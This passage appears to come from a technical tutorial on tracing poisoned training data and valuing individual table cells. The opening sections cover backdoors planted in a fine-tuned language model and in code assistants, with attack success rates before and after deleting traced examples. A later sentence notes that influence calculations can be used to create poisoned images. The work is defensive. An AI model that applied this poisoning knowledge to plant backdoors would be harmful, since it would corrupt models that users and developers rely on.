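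### Does removing the traced examples remove the backdoor?

Li and colleagues deleted the 500 highest-ranked examples under each method, retrained Qwen3-8B on the other 4,500, and measured the attack success rate again.

| Examples deleted | Share of the poison among them | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 poisoned examples, from the true list | 100% | 5.0% |
| TracIn, score of the bad answer | 84% | 5.3% |
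| TracIn, margin of the bad answer | 75% | 5.1% |
| TracIn, loss on whole response | 50% | 56.3% |
| Representation similarity | 49% | 56.8% |
| LESS, margin of the bad answer | 24% | 80.3% |
| Gradient similarity, score of the bad answer | 22% | 79.5% |
| TRAK, score of the bad answer | 20% | 81.1% |
| TracIn, loss on explanation | 11% | 79.5% |
| Random | 11% | 80.9% |

The two best versions of TracIn removed the backdoor as completely as deleting all the poison would have, and accuracy on clean questions changed by less than one percentage point. Gradient similarity, TRAK and LESS found about twice as much poison as random deletion, but deleting what they found had no effect on the attack with the settings in the table.

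The defender evidently did not have to find every poisoned example. The trigger stopped working with the TracIn margin, which left about 126 poisoned examples, but worked as well as ever with LESS, which left about 380. The threshold seems to lie between these numbers, and the results for methods that found half the poison suggest that it is sharp. With those methods, the backdoor's success rates averaged 56% but varied widely, as one would expect if it nearly vanished in one of the three runs and survived almost intact in the other two. Another attacker's backdoor could need far fewer examples, so a recall of 75% does not guarantee protection in general.

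When LESS used the loss on the whole response, it found only 11% of the poison, no more than random deletion, yet the average attack success rate fell to 62%. Here too, the spread suggests that one of the three runs failed to relearn the backdoor, probably by luck. A defender who retrained only once and got that run would have been misled into crediting the tracing.

All these deletions also removed exactly as many examples as had been poisoned, a number that a real defender would not know. Tracing ranks the examples but doesn't show how many to delete. It also produces a ranking when the bad output was an ordinary mistake and there was no attack.

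### Searching by meaning

An investigator can also look for training examples that contain the same bad behaviour as the output. CodeTracer does this for programming assistants that write insecure code when a cue appears in the prompt. According to Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants*, researchers at the University of Louisville and the University of North Texas designed it for investigators who have only the fine-tuning data, the prompt and the resulting insecure code.

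CodeTracer works in three stages:

1. A language model, GPT-4.1, reads the insecure code and summarises what makes it unsafe, leaving out surface details such as variable names.
2. A code-search model, UniXcoder, looks through the training files for code with the same underlying logic and keeps the 500 best matches.
3. GPT-4.1 compares each match with the summary and decides whether it contains the same unsafe pattern.

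The researchers hid a small number of poisoned files among more than a million Python files from public repositories. Help Net Security reports that CodeTracer missed fewer than 3% of the poisoned files across several attacks, and that deleting the files it flagged brought the attack success rate close to zero. Each case took about 47 seconds and cost roughly a third of a dollar. CodeTracer remained accurate with eight million benign files. Two attacks aimed at CodeTracer, padding the malicious functions with filler and adding comments to mislead the language model, raised the miss rate to only a few per cent.

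None of the three stages estimates training influence or examines the poisoned model. A file that turns off certificate checks matches the summary whether an attacker planted it or a careless programmer wrote it. Help Net Security points out that the three unsafe patterns in the main tests are common in ordinary code, so a low false-positive rate means little unless the benign files included enough harmless examples of those patterns. One search can return at most 500 matches, so it could not find every poisoned file in an attack that planted more than that.

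Searching by meaning can trace poison only if it resembles the bad output, and sometimes it does not. Models fine-tuned on insecure code can start giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment. CodeTracer would be unlikely to connect a sexist remark with a file-permission bug. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) tested whether gradient similarity could make such connections. They scored 6,000 insecure code examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones by each example's average gradient similarity to harmful answers that the fine-tuned model had given to non-programming questions.

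In random pairs of one insecure and one secure example, the insecure one scored higher 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model and 60.4% for a Qwen model, where chance is 50%. The Mistral result is good evidence of a connection that no reader of the text would see. The Qwen result is too weak to support deleting examples, since many secure ones would rank above insecure ones. These experiments had no planted trigger, so they do not show that the method would find a backdoor.

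Reddy and colleagues also showed that gradient similarity is now practical for large datasets. They compressed each gradient and used only the last four blocks of the network, which let them process all 939,343 examples of a public fine-tuning collection in about an hour on eight high-end processors. They then removed the 20% of examples whose gradients best matched a set of unsafe responses. Models trained on the rest were harder to jailbreak, with the success rate of one automated attack falling by up to 22%, and kept most or all of their general ability. Nobody had tampered with this collection, so the result concerns safety in general rather than poisoning.

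### What the defender must already hold

Besides the training data and a bad output, each method has requirements of its own, which may decide the choice before accuracy does.

| Method | Access to the model | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions, gradient similarity | Final parameters | The bad answer, and a suitable measure of it |
| TracIn | Several checkpoints saved during training | The bad answer, and a suitable measure of it |
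| Representation similarity | Internal representations | Only the triggered input |
| RepT | Representations and gradients at one layer | The bad answer, and a few examples for choosing the layer |
| InfoLoss | Final parameters | The class whose score to explain |
| Daunce | Token probabilities, and usually a fine-tuning service | About 50 extra fine-tuning runs |
| CodeTracer | None | The prompt and the insecure code, and a second language model |

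TracIn has the best evidence, as the only training-influence method here that removed a backdoor in a test that included innocent examples containing the trigger. But a company that discarded its checkpoints can't use it. Saving them costs little compared with training, but a company has to decide to do so before it has any reason to suspect an attack. A customer who fine-tuned a closed model through a supplier has few options besides Daunce, or a search by meaning if the poison resembles the bad output.

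The lender's model is an ensemble of decision trees, which has no gradients to compare, and none of the experiments above tested these methods on tables. The idea behind Daunce should still work, because it requires only losses, and the lender already has hundreds of trees trained on different samples of the data. If the trees whose samples contained few branch 77 rows refuse the applicant and the others approve her, the losses on the branch 77 rows will rise and fall with the loss on the approval. Row 4 could then rank near the top of the list, despite its high out-of-bag score.

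## How is a value assigned to a single cell?

Tracing may lead the lender to row 4, but the lender needs a value for each cell to find the trigger in that row or the faulty income in row 3.

### The hole left by a missing cell

Data Shapley compares a model trained with a row to a model trained without it. This is easy because a table with one row fewer is still a complete table, and so is a table with one column fewer. But if the lender removes only the income in row 3, the table has a hole:

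| Row | Age | Income | Years in job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 52,000 | 9 |
| 2 | 38 | 61,000 | 11 |
| 3 | 52 | ? | 24 |

Many learning algorithms need a number in every cell. The lender could fill the empty cell with the average income, but then the change in accuracy would depend on the average as well as on the −1. Shapley values make this problem worse because they use subsets of every size, and keeping only a random half of the cells leaves empty cells throughout the table.

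Liu, Just and colleagues (2023), in *2D-Shapley*, use this approach only as a baseline. The baseline treats each cell as a player and fills the gaps with column averages. They object to its symmetry condition, which requires that reordering the players does not change their values. Reordering whole rows or whole columns is harmless, but reordering single cells could put an income of 61,000 in the age column.

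### Comparing four complete blocks

2D-Shapley avoids holes by training only on complete blocks. A block consists of a set of rows $S$ and a set of columns $F$, with every cell where they cross. Its utility $h(S,F)$ is the performance of a model trained on that block. The marginal contribution of the cell in row $i$ and column $j$ is

$$M_{ij}(S,F)=\big[h(S\cup i,F\cup j)-h(S,F\cup j)\big]-\big[h(S\cup i,F)-h(S,F)\big]$$

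The first bracket is what row $i$ adds when the model can use column $j$, and the second is what the row adds when the model cannot. The cell's contribution is the difference between them.

Suppose $S$ contains 20 other borrowers and $F$ contains age and years in job. These accuracies are invented:

| Columns | Without row 3 | With row 3 | Row 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, years in job | 0.70 | 0.72 | +0.02 |
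| Age, years in job, income | 0.78 | 0.77 | −0.01 |

The income cell's contribution is −0.01 − 0.02 = −0.03. Row 3 helps the model until its income comes into use.

For a table with $n$ rows and $m$ columns, the 2D-Shapley value averages this contribution over all sets of other rows and other columns:

$$\psi_{ij}=\frac{1}{nm}\sum_{S}\sum_{F}\frac{M_{ij}(S,F)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}\binom{m-1}{|F|}}$$

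As in Data Shapley, the binomial coefficients give every size the same weight, here for rows and columns separately.

A table with two rows and two columns is too small to train a useful model, but small enough to show the full calculation. Row A is correct, and row B has a wrong income. Each block of rows and columns has an invented score, which represents the gain in accuracy over guessing. A block with no rows or no columns scores zero.

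| Rows in the block | Years in job | Income | Both columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| B | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.02 |
| A and B | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.20 |

For the income in row B, there are four contributions to average:

- With no other row or column, it is −0.10.
- With years in job already present, it is 0.02 − 0.10 = −0.08.
- With row A already present, it is 0.12 − 0.20 = −0.08.
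- With both present, it is (0.20 − 0.24) − (0.14 − 0.10) = −0.08.

The average is −0.085. The same calculation for the other cells gives:

| Row | Years in job | Income | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.035 | 0.175 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.075 | −0.085 | −0.01 |
| Column total | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.20 |

Liu and colleagues prove that each row total is the row's ordinary Shapley value, and each column total is the column's. Row B's total is close to zero, so Data Shapley would make it look unimportant. The cell values show that a harmful income almost cancels a useful job history. In a breast cancer dataset, Liu and colleagues found two records with similar row values but unrelated cell values.

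### The four axioms

The formula is the only one that meets four conditions, or axioms:

- Linearity: if the utility is a weighted sum of two scores, a cell's value is the same weighted sum of its values under each score.
- Dummy: if the marginal contribution is the same number $c$ for every choice of $S$ and $F$, the cell's value is $c$. A cell that never makes a difference therefore gets zero.
- Symmetry: renumbering the rows or the columns does not change any cell's value. Rows and columns move separately, so an income always stays in the income column.
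- Efficiency: the values of all the cells add up to the performance of a model trained on the whole table.

None of this assigns a value to the label. Liu and colleagues assume that an outside party supplies the labels, and they leave valuing cells and labels together to later work. This affects row 2 of the lending table, where every cell is correct and only the label is false. The row's Shapley value is negative, and its cells' values must add up to it, so at least one correct cell must get a negative value.

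### What 2D-Shapley costs

A table with ten rows and five columns has $2^{15}$, or 32,768, possible blocks, far fewer than the $2^{50}$ subsets of its 50 cells. But a real table still has far too many blocks to train a model on each.

Liu and colleagues therefore sample random orders of the rows and columns. For each pair of orders, they visit the cells one by one, each time training a model on the rows and columns up to that point. Each cell needs only one new model, because they already have the other three scores from neighbouring cells. They average the results over many pairs of orders, and found that 500 pairs were enough for the values to settle. Even so, valuing 100,000 cells of a census dataset took more than seven hours.

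### 2D-KNN

Their faster method, 2D-KNN, does not train a model. In the marginal contribution, both brackets measure what row $i$ adds to other rows while the columns stay fixed. Averaged over all sets of other rows, each bracket becomes an ordinary Shapley value for the row. KNN-Shapley can calculate that value exactly by sorting the rows by distance. Only the average over column orders remains:

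$$\psi_{ij}=\frac{1}{m!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[\phi_i^{\text{KNN}}(F_\pi\cup j)-\phi_i^{\text{KNN}}(F_\pi)\Big]$$

Here $\pi$ is an order of the columns, $F_\pi$ contains the columns before $j$ in that order, and $\phi_i^{\text{KNN}}(F)$ is the KNN-Shapley value of row $i$ when only the columns in $F$ are used to compute the distance. A cell's value is thus the average change in its row's value when its column is added to the distance computation.

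This example uses one validation applicant, who repaid and has nine years in the job and an income of 50,000. There are three training rows, and $k$ is 1. The income in row B is wrong.

| Row | Years | Income | Label | Row value, years only | Row value, income only | Row value, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 48,000 | repaid | 1/2 | 5/6 | 5/6 |
| B | 9 | −1,000 | repaid | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
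| C | 3 | 5,000 | defaulted | 0 | −1/6 | −1/6 |

If years in job comes before income, adding income lowers row B's value from 1/2 to 1/3, a loss of 1/6. If income comes first, adding it raises the row's value from zero to 1/3. The income cell's value is the average of these two changes, 1/12, or about 0.08. This is lower than the 0.25 for the row's years in job, but it is still positive because KNN-Shapley values are inflated, so zero is as poor a cutoff for cells as for rows.

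The lowest value in this table goes to a correct cell. The income in row C gets −1/6 because the error in row B moved row B away from the validation applicant, which left row C as the second-nearest row. If row B's income were 53,000, row C's income would get zero. More validation applicants, including some who defaulted, would give row C credit of its own, but an error in one cell can still change the values of others. Liu and colleagues saw this when they added errors to the breast cancer data. Most of the corrupted cells got low values, but the values of other cells also shifted, and the range of values widened in both directions.

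2D-KNN valued the 100,000 census cells in 88 seconds. Liu and colleagues say the running time grows as $PTmn^2\log n$, for $P$ column orders and $T$ validation examples. This looks like an overestimate, since one sort is enough to value every row against a validation example, and their run took only eight times longer with 100,000 cells than with 1,000.

The number of columns is a bigger problem. Sun and colleagues ran 2D-KNN on 1,000 rows at a time, with 1,000 column orders. This took about three minutes on a table with six columns and 74 minutes on one with 166. Like KNN-Shapley, 2D-KNN also depends on a clean validation set and a nearest-neighbour classifier.

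### 2D-OOB

Sun and colleagues based 2D-OOB on Data-OOB instead of the Shapley value. The algorithm has five steps:

1. Draw $n$ examples at random from the $n$ training examples, with replacement.
2. Draw a random subset of the columns, usually half of them.
3. Train a decision tree on the drawn examples, using only the drawn columns.
4. Repeat these steps until there are $B$ trees. Sun and colleagues use 1,000.
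5. For each cell, take the trees that used its column but did not train on its row, and calculate the share that predict the row's label.

An ordinary random forest also draws columns at random, but usually makes a new draw at every split, so most trees use many columns. Here each tree keeps the same columns throughout, so the method can compare trees that used a column with trees that did not.

In symbols, the value of cell $j$ in example $i$ is

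$$\psi_{ij}=\frac{\sum_{b=1}^{B}\mathbb{1}(w_{bi}=0,\ j\in S_b)\,T\big(y_i,\hat f_b(x_{i,S_b})\big)}{\sum_{b=1}^{B}\mathbb{1}(w_{bi}=0,\ j\in S_b)}$$

$S_b$ is now the set of columns that tree $b$ used, and $x_{i,S_b}$ contains the cells of example $i$ in those columns. The other symbols mean the same as in Data-OOB. With 1,000 trees that each use half the columns, about 185 trees contribute to each cell's value.

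Suppose a row has three cells, and six trees did not train on it. Two trees used each pair of cells:

| Cells used | Trees | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | 1 |

Four trees used cell 1 and two of them were right, so its value is 0.50. Cell 2 gets 3/4 = 0.75, and cell 3 gets 1/4 = 0.25. A defender looking for a noisy cell would inspect cell 3 first.

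The mean of the three values is 0.50. This equals the row's overall out-of-bag score, since three of the six trees were right. Sun and colleagues prove a general version of this link. If $\phi_i(S)$ is the Data-OOB score of example $i$ from trees that used the columns $S$, then

$$\psi_{ij}=\mathbb{E}\big[\phi_i(S)\mid j\in S\big]$$

A cell value is therefore an average of Data-OOB scores over the column sets that include the cell. The mean of a row's cell values is also an average of these scores. This mean equals the share of correct trees exactly when every column appears in the same number of trees, as in the example, and should be close to it with 1,000 trees.

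2D-OOB is much faster than 2D-KNN. Across 12 tables with 1,000 rows each, it took an average of seven seconds, compared with 27 minutes for 2D-KNN. Like Data-OOB, it needs no clean validation set.

### Good cells in bad company

In the three-cell example, both trees that used cell 1 with cell 2 were right, but cell 1 got only 0.50 because the other two trees combined it with cell 3. In this way, a bad cell lowers the values of the other cells in its row.

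To see how much, suppose a row has ten cells, one of them corrupt, and each tree uses five columns. Trees that use the corrupt cell are right 30% of the time, and the others are right 90% of the time. The corrupt cell gets 0.30. A sound cell shares its tree with the corrupt one in four cases out of nine, so it gets

$$\tfrac{4}{9}\times 0.30+\tfrac{5}{9}\times 0.90\approx 0.63$$

instead of 0.90. With two columns per tree, a sound cell would get 0.83 if the accuracies stayed the same, which makes the corrupt cell easier to pick out. But only about 74 trees would then contribute to each value, and a tree with two columns may not predict much. At the other extreme, if every tree used every column, all the cells in a row would get the same value.

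### A term for unusual values

Checking whether predictions are correct does not always reveal a noisy cell. Suppose an extra zero in row 1 turned an income of 52,000 into 520,000. A tree that predicts "repaid" for anyone who earns more than 30,000 still gets the row right, so the wrong income can have a high data value.

When looking for noisy cells, Sun and colleagues therefore add a second term to $T$:

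$$T=\mathbb{1}\big(y_i=\hat f_b(x_{i,S_b})\big)+d(x_i,y_i)$$

The term $d$ is the negative, rescaled distance between the example and the average example with the same label in the tree's sample. An income of 520,000 is far from the average for borrowers who repaid, so $d$ lowers the score. The distance presumably uses only the tree's own columns, since a distance over the whole row could not show which cell was unusual. Their results for noisy cells therefore come partly from data valuation and partly from ordinary outlier detection. They left out $d$ when looking for triggers and when averaging cell values to score rows.

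### Valuing rows first and explaining the values afterwards

A defender who already has a value for each row could try to explain it with standard tools. Sun and colleagues tested a two-stage method. They first calculated the Data-OOB score of every row, then trained a tree-based model to predict that score from the row's cells and label. They then used TreeSHAP to divide each prediction among the cells. TreeSHAP also calculates Shapley values, but the players are the inputs for a single row, and they share the difference between the model's prediction for that row and its average prediction.

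Suppose the average Data-OOB score is 0.70 and row 3 scores 0.30. The second model predicts 0.40 for row 3, and TreeSHAP divides the 0.30 gap between the average and this prediction into 0.22 for income, 0.05 for years in job and 0.03 for everything else. This points to the right cell, but it explains the predicted score of 0.40, not the actual score of 0.30. The second model is also trained on only one score per row, so it has to learn from other rows which cells cause low scores, and it has little to learn from if hardly any of them have an income near −1. 2D-OOB has more direct evidence, because some of its trees predicted row 3 using the income and others predicted it without.

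In tests with noisy cells, 2D-OOB had an average AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.72 for the two-stage method, and scored higher on all 12 datasets. Sun and colleagues suggest that 2D-OOB did better because it values rows and cells together. The distance term may explain some of the gap, since 2D-OOB used it in this test and the two-stage method apparently did not. The two-stage method was also slower. Its advantage, in principle, is that TreeSHAP can attribute part of a row's low value to the label, which is an input to the second model, while 2D-OOB has to attribute all of it to the cells.

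### Why a low value is not proof of an error

A low 2D-OOB value means that the cell is associated with wrong predictions, which can happen for several reasons. Like a Data-OOB score, the value does not measure an effect on the model.

In row 2, the income of 61,000 is correct and the label "defaulted" is false. Trees that use the income will tend to predict "repaid", which counts as wrong because it doesn't match the label. The more informative a correct cell is, the lower its value can be when the label is false. The accurate low income of the seasonal worker who repaid in the earlier example can get a low value for a similar reason.

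All the cells in a column can also have low values because the column is irrelevant. A tree that uses it has one fewer useful column, so it makes more mistakes on every row. A defender can check for this by comparing the suspect cell with others in the same column. Small differences may be due to chance, since a value based on 185 trees can easily be off by 0.04.

A backdoor reverses the ranking. Once the trees have learned the trigger, those that use the branch code in row 4 predict the false label "repaid" and count as right, while those that cannot use it predict "defaulted" and count as wrong, so the trigger has the highest value in the row. Sun and colleagues therefore inspect the lowest values first when they look for noisy cells and the highest first when they look for triggers. A defender who doesn't know which fault is present would have to check both ends of the ranking. In a clean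 row, a high value usually just means that the cell is informative.

A defender can also test directly whether a cell is unusual, without using the label. *RobPy* (2024) describes a software package that includes DetectDeviatingCells, an algorithm that predicts each cell from the other cells in its row, using correlations that outliers do not easily distort. It flags a cell that differs from its prediction by more than about 2.5 times the typical error. If it predicts an income of 60,000 for row 3, with a typical error of 10,000, it flags the recorded −1 because the difference is about six times the typical error. The test does not show whether the cell affects the model, and it could miss a trigger with an ordinary value.

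### Newer methods

Some recent work on tables still assigns values only to whole rows or columns. *Tab-Shapley* (2025) calculates Shapley values for columns from the number of anomalous and normal entries in each record, so the values measure data quality rather than model performance. It uses a simple formula instead of summing over subsets.

*TICDA* (Benihaddadene, Bhan and colleagues, 2026) values rows for tabular foundation models, which are pretrained networks that take a table of labelled rows and predict new rows without further training. Ordinary influence functions do not apply because the network's parameters never change. *TICDA* instead fits a linear model to the network's internal representations of the rows and calculates each row's influence on that model. With 20% of the labels wrong in 38 datasets, the AUC was 0.88 with one network and 0.89 with another, and the calculation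 took less than three seconds. But each representation combines all the cells in a row, so the score does not show which cell is at fault.

Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, do value single cells, but for one query at a time. They start with gradient similarity in its cosine form, for a training image $i$ and a query $q$:

$$C(i;q)=\cos\big(\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(q;\theta),\ \nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(i;\theta)\big)$$

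They then calculate how this score would respond to a small change in each pixel of the training image, $\nabla_{x_i}C(i;q)$. This gives a map of the pixels that matter most to the connection between the two images. A single map is noisy, so they average the maps from 50 copies of the image, each with random noise added. The map depends on the query. For a training photograph of a person and a dog, the person stood out when the query showed a person, and the dog stood out when it showed a dog.

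They explain the aim with a small regression. The true rule is $y=x_1+x_2$, but in every training example except one, $x_2$ is zero. The exception is (0, 2), with the label 2. For the query (0, 3), ridge regression with a penalty of 1 predicts 2.4. Attribution by example gives all the credit to the exception. Attribution by cell gives it all to that example's second cell, which contributes

$$2\times 2\times\frac{3}{2^2+1}=2.4$$

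The factors are the label, the cell and the weight the fitted model gives this cell for the query. That weight also depends on the cell, since the $2^2$ in the denominator comes from the cell. The calculation therefore divides up the prediction the model made, but it does not show what the model would predict if someone corrected the cell.

The lender cannot apply the pixel method directly to a model made of decision trees, because a tree's output changes in jumps and has no useful gradient. An attacker can also use much the same calculation as the pixel method. Bacha and George trace this calculation to 2017 work by Koh and Liang, who used the influence of single pixels to create poisoned images.

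## How accurately do cell values find noisy cells in tables?

Sun and colleagues tested 2D-OOB by damaging cells in the 12 tables from their label-flip experiment and checking how low those cells ranked. The tables had between six and 166 columns. In each sample of 1,000 rows, they chose 20% of the rows at random and replaced 20% of the cells in each of those rows with extreme values, so 4% of all cells were noisy. The damaged columns differed from row to row. They ran the experiment 30 times on each table.

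To get an extreme value, they fitted a normal distribution to the column and drew from the 1% farthest from the mean, which is at least 2.58 standard deviations away. If the lender's incomes averaged 50,000 with a standard deviation of 20,000, the false incomes would be below about −1,500 or above about 101,500. The −1 in row 3 would be slightly less extreme than any of them.

The table shows each method's AUC. The last two columns are from a harder version of the test, in which Sun and colleagues damaged half the cells in half the rows (25% of all cells).

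| Dataset | Columns | 2D-OOB | Two-stage method | 2D-KNN | 2D-OOB, 25% noisy | 2D-KNN, 25% noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lawschool | 6 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| electricity | 6 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| fried | 10 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| 2dplanes | 10 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| creditcard | 23 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| pol | 48 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
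| MiniBooNE | 50 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| jannis | 54 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| nomao | 89 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| vehicle_sensIT | 100 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| gas_drift | 128 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| musk | 166 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Average | | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.59 |

2D-OOB scored highest on every table, although its lead over 2D-KNN was small on gas_drift and creditcard. It was also more than 200 times faster. On three further tables with more than two classes, 2D-OOB scored between 0.81 and 0.88, and 2D-KNN between 0.57 and 0.85.

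The fall from 0.83 to 0.71 makes the harder version look worse than it is. With 25% of the cells noisy, even a perfect ranking has an AUC of only 0.875, compared with 0.98 when 4% are noisy. A fairer comparison uses the chance $R$ that a random noisy cell ranks below a random clean one. If a share $p$ of the cells is noisy, then

$$\text{AUC}=\frac{p}{2}+(1-p)R$$

For 2D-OOB, $R$ falls from 84% to 78%. For 2D-KNN, it falls from 68% to 62%.

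Some decline is expected, because a noisy cell lowers the values of the good cells in its row. Suppose a row has ten cells and each tree uses five columns. If two cells are noisy, 28% of the trees that use a given good cell avoid both. If five are noisy, fewer than 1% avoid all five, so there is almost no evidence of how well the good cells predict without the noisy ones.

### Does inspecting 30% of the cells find 90% of the errors?

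Sun and colleagues say that on every dataset, 2D-OOB finds over 90% of the noisy cells when the lowest-ranked 30% of cells are checked, while 2D-KNN needs nearly 90% of cells to be checked to find as many. The result on the creditcard dataset makes this claim hard to believe.

A useful ranking normally has its highest rate of hits at the start, so the detection curve rises steeply and then flattens. If such a curve reaches 90% after 30% of the inspections, the area under it is at least

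$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.3)(0.9)+(0.7)\frac{0.9+1}{2}=0.80$$

The AUC on creditcard was 0.72, which means that a curve of the usual shape reached at most 74% by the 30% mark. The AUC was also below 0.80 on electricity, MiniBooNE and nomao.

The claim is probably a generous reading of the average curves. It could still be true if a curve stayed low at first and then climbed quickly just before the 30% mark, but then the cells that 2D-OOB ranks as most suspect would be mostly clean.

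Even if it were true everywhere, the inspector would still have to check many clean cells to find the errors. In a table with 1,000 rows and ten columns, 400 of the 10,000 cells would be noisy. The inspector would check 3,000 cells and find about 360 errors, a precision of 12%.

### How much of the result comes from the distance term?

Sun and colleagues included the distance term $d$ in this experiment, so the main results do not show how well out-of-bag predictions alone find noisy cells.

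Suppose a column has nothing to do with repayment, and one of its cells is 2.9 standard deviations from the mean, about the average for the false values in the experiment. Changing that cell does not consistently improve or worsen the trees' predictions, but the cell adds 8.4 to the squared distance, while an ordinary cell adds about 1. If each tree uses five columns and the distance is taken over those columns, the typical distance is $\sqrt{12.4}\approx 3.5$ for trees that use the bad cell and $\sqrt{5}\approx 2.2$ for trees that don't. Before rescaling, the distance term gives about −3.5 to the bad cell, −2.8 to sound cells in the same ten-cell row, and −2.2 to cells in clean rows, so this term alone is enough to rank the bad cell lowest.

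The results on jannis suggest that the distance term $d$ matters in practice. Data-OOB did worse at finding flipped labels on jannis than on any of the other 11 tables, presumably because trees often predict its labels badly. Yet 2D-OOB's AUC for noisy cells there was 0.83, equal to its average. The two-stage method, which apparently had no distance term, scored 0.62 on jannis, and this was the widest gap between the two methods. Settling the question would require a run of 2D-OOB without $d$ on the same damaged tables, which Sun and colleagues do not report.

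They also do not report how well a much simpler rule would work, such as sorting cells by their distance from the column mean in standard deviations, which needs no labels or trees. In a normally distributed column of 1,000 cells, about 40 would be noisy, and only about ten clean cells would be as extreme. The simple rule would then have an AUC of about 0.975, close to the maximum of 1. Real columns are often skewed or have many genuine extremes, as the bills and payments in creditcard probably do, so the rule would do worse on some of the 12 tables. It might still beat 0.83 on others.

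### Changing the model and its settings

2D-OOB can use models other than decision trees. The average AUC was 0.80 with logistic regression, 0.82 with a small neural network with one hidden layer, and 0.83 with two hidden layers. The best model varied by table. Trees scored 0.88 on lawschool, compared with 0.81 for logistic regression, but logistic regression was slightly better on gas_drift. The similar averages are reassuring, but the distance term $d$ may account for some of the similarity, since it does not depend on which model makes the predictions.

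The number of trees made little difference. The average AUC was 0.81 with 500 trees and 0.83 with either 1,000 or 3,000, so a defender gains nothing by using more than the default of 1,000.

The share of columns given to each tree also seems unimportant on average, with AUCs of 0.81, 0.83 and 0.82 for a quarter, a half and three quarters of the columns. But it made a large difference on some datasets. On pol, using a quarter of the columns reduced the AUC from 0.82 to 0.66, perhaps because trees with so few columns miss the ones that matter. On electricity, smaller shares were better, with AUCs of 0.79 for a quarter and 0.73 for three quarters. A defender could damage some cells in a trusted part of the table and choose the share that finds them best.

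### Repairing the cells

Finding a noisy cell is useful if someone can then correct it. Sun and colleagues simulated an expert who knows the true value of any cell. They restored the original values a few cells at a time, starting with the lowest-valued cells. After each step, they trained a logistic regression model and measured its accuracy on 3,000 test examples. Accuracy rose steadily with the 2D-OOB ranking, but there was no comparable improvement with the 2D-KNN ranking.

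False alarms in this experiment only waste the expert's time, because restoring the true value of a clean cell changes nothing. But a lender who cannot contact the borrower may have no true value to restore, so Sun and colleagues also tried replacing each suspect cell with the average of the other cells in its column. A false alarm then destroys correct information. If 250 of the first 1,000 cells are noisy, averaging removes 250 extreme values but also overwrites 750 correct ones.

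2D-OOB again did better than 2D-KNN and random replacement. Accuracy held up or improved as the lowest-valued cells were replaced with column averages. Sun and colleagues plot both repair experiments as curves and don't give figures for the gain, so the results are better evidence about what order to make repairs in than about how much accuracy a defender would recover.

The gain would probably also depend on the final model. An extreme income can shift a logistic regression's coefficients substantially. A decision tree only compares the income with a threshold, so it treats 520,000 much like 52,000 if both are above it. A lender whose final model is a forest of decision trees may therefore gain less from the same repairs.

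### The original tests of 2D-Shapley

Liu and colleagues had earlier got better results with 2D-KNN on tables they had damaged themselves. In a breast cancer dataset, they replaced 50 cells, 2% of the total, with values that were improbable for their columns. 90% of the replaced cells were among the 5% that 2D-KNN valued lowest. With their baseline, ordinary Shapley values for single cells, finding all the replaced cells required inspecting over 90% of the table's cells.

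They also varied the share of damaged cells from 1% to 15%. They report a very high detection rate within the first 200 inspections at every level, falling slightly as errors became more common. This cannot be right at 15%, because if 50 cells are 2% of the table, 15% is about 375 cells, and 200 inspections can find at most 53% of those.

Their second test used a more realistic mistake. In the age column of a census table, they swapped the digits of 15 entries, turning 17 into 71, 18 into 81, 19 into 91, or the reverse. These are all possible ages, so a check for impossible values would not catch them. 2D-Shapley found 80% of the errors in fewer than 1,800 inspections, about a quarter of what the baseline needed. That is encouraging for such a subtle error, but it still means checking up to 150 cells for each of the 12 errors found. The test was also small, so finding one error more or fewer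 would change the detection rate by almost seven percentage points.

In a third experiment, Liu and colleagues added no errors to three ordinary tables. They replaced the lowest-valued cells with column averages, which improved a decision tree's accuracy by at least 2%. Replacing the highest-valued cells first made accuracy fall quickly. So the values carry some information about which cells help a model. But the algorithm computes the values from test examples, and the researchers describe only a training set and a test set for each table. If they measured accuracy on the same test examples, some of the improvement may come from fitting the table to those examples.

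The breast cancer result does not contradict 2D-KNN's average of 0.67 in Sun and colleagues' experiment, because the tables, the amount of damage and the settings were all different.

### Errors that look plausible

Most of these experiments treat a noisy cell as an extreme number in a random place. Researchers who study data cleaning use a wider definition. For Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Ensembling LLM-Induced Decision Trees for Explainable and Robust Error Detection*, a cell is an error whenever it differs from the entry in the correct table, whether or not it affects a model. They distinguish five kinds:

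- missing values, such as a blank email address;
- typos, such as a misspelt domain name;
- pattern violations, such as a date written 15/06/1981 in a column of dates like 1981-06-15;
- outliers, such as an age of −5;
- rule violations, in which two cells contradict each other, such as an age and a date of birth.

Their detector, ForestED, gives a language model a summary of the table and a few sample rows, and has it write a decision tree of checks. Some checks are simple rules about format or range. Others use a small neural network that looks at relations between columns, since a simple rule can miss those. ForestED builds several such trees from different rows and combines their verdicts, giving more weight to reliable trees. The probability that a cell is wrong is

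$$P=\frac{\eta\prod_r a_r}{\eta\prod_r a_r+(1-\eta)\prod_r b_r}$$

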